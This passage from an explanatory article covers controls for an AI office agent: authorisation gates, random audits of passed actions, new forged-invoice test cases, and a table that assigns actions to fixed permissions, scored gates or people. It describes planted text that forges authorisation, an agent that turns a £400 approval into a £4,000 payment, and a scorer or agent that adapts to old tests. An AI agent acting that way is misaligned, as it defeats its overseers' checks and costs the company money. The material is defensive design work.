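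How well the method works depends on who can grant authorisation. When Iyer and Babu let planted text forge authorisation, the attack success rate returned to 25 percent. Their benchmark also defines approval loosely. For example, reading a file counts as approval to delete it. The results of exactly 0 and 25 percent reflect how they built the tasks, 20 of 80 of which contained a shortcut, so they aren't estimates for a real office.

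Authorisation also doesn't limit how the agent uses a tool afterwards. A clerk might confirm a £400 payment to one supplier, and the agent could then use the payment tool to send £4,000 to another. The company can prevent this by limiting each approval to a particular account, amount and invoice.

### Looking at what the gate let through

A gate's log shows which actions it blocked, but an action it wrongly passed looks the same as a safe one until someone discovers the damage. The company also has to check some passed actions to notice that a score is becoming less reliable.

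The earlier gate misses 10 of the 100 harmful actions in every 10,000. If staff check 500 passed actions at random, they have about a 41 percent chance of finding at least one of those 10. If the agent changes and the gate starts to miss 50, the chance rises to 93 percent. With an audit of this size, staff would probably detect a sharp decline in the score's performance but could easily miss a modest one. If they find no harmful actions, the company can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the share of harmful actions among those passed is below about 3 divided by the number of checks, or 0.6 percent for 500 checks.

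The audit has to sample actions at random, and the agent shouldn't be able to predict which ones. Staff who examine only low scores will never find the harmful actions that scored 0.95. The company can still check expensive actions more often, as long as it adjusts for this when estimating the total number of problems. If staff check every payment above £400 and one in 20 of the rest, each problem they find in the smaller payments counts as 20. Staff should check the most serious actions before they take effect, so that the audit also prevents harm.

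New test cases give results sooner because the company doesn't have to wait for rare harm to occur. It could submit 100 newly written forged invoices to a copy of the system that can't move money. A gate with a 10 percent miss rate should pass about ten of them, so passing 25 would be a clear warning. If the gate passes that many but still catches nearly all of last year's forgeries, the scorer or the agent has probably adapted to the old test.

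Test cases stop being new once developers use them to adjust the scorer or train the agent, so someone has to keep writing more. The company needs random audits as well as new cases, because people write forgeries of kinds they already know about, while audits can find harm that nobody thought to test for. It should also check a sample of blocked actions, since the LEASH experiments show that one can say little about false blocks when nobody labels the blocked actions.

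### The office agent, action by action

The company can use different designs for different actions its agent takes. A fixed permission suits an action if the right decision is nearly always the same. A score is useful when a mistake would do little damage and the right decision depends on details that the scorer can see. A person should decide when a single mistake could do great damage and a phone call can supply information that the scorer lacks.

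| Action | Who or what decides | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read invoices, search the supplier list, draft a message | Fixed permission: allowed | Easy to undo or without outside effect, and too frequent to check |
| Move files within a project folder | Fixed permission: allowed, with old versions kept | A mistake costs a few minutes |
| Erase payment records, export passwords | Fixed permission: no such tool | The office agent never needs to do this |
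| Email a known contact | Scored gate | Usually harmless, but the content and attachments matter |
| Pay up to £400 to an account already on file | Scored gate with a daily limit | Frequent, with a small and bounded loss |
| Pay a larger sum | Person | One missed forgery costs more than many checks |
| Add or change a supplier's bank details | Person, who phones a known number | It redirects every later payment |
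| Share a folder outside the company | Person | Nobody can take back a copy |

For the small payments, the scorer should give a calibrated probability of forgery so that the cut-off can vary with the amount. Under the cost rule, the cut-off falls from about 33 percent for a £40 payment to 4.8 percent for a £400 payment. The system could ask a clerk about a payment close to its cut-off, as in Safety Sentry.

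A daily limit on automatic payments protects a company when the score is wrong. If the limit is £1,000, a forger who completely fools the scorer can take at most that much before the next day's check. The payment system should enforce the limit itself, using the bank's records, so that nothing the agent writes can change it.

Changes to bank details face the strictest rule, even though they move no money. If the agent could make them freely, an account from a forged invoice would count as "already on file", and small payments to it would go through the lenient gate. The clerk who approves a change should confirm it by calling a phone number from the company's own records, since the one on the invoice may belong to the forger. These changes are rare in most offices, so the clerk has time to call.
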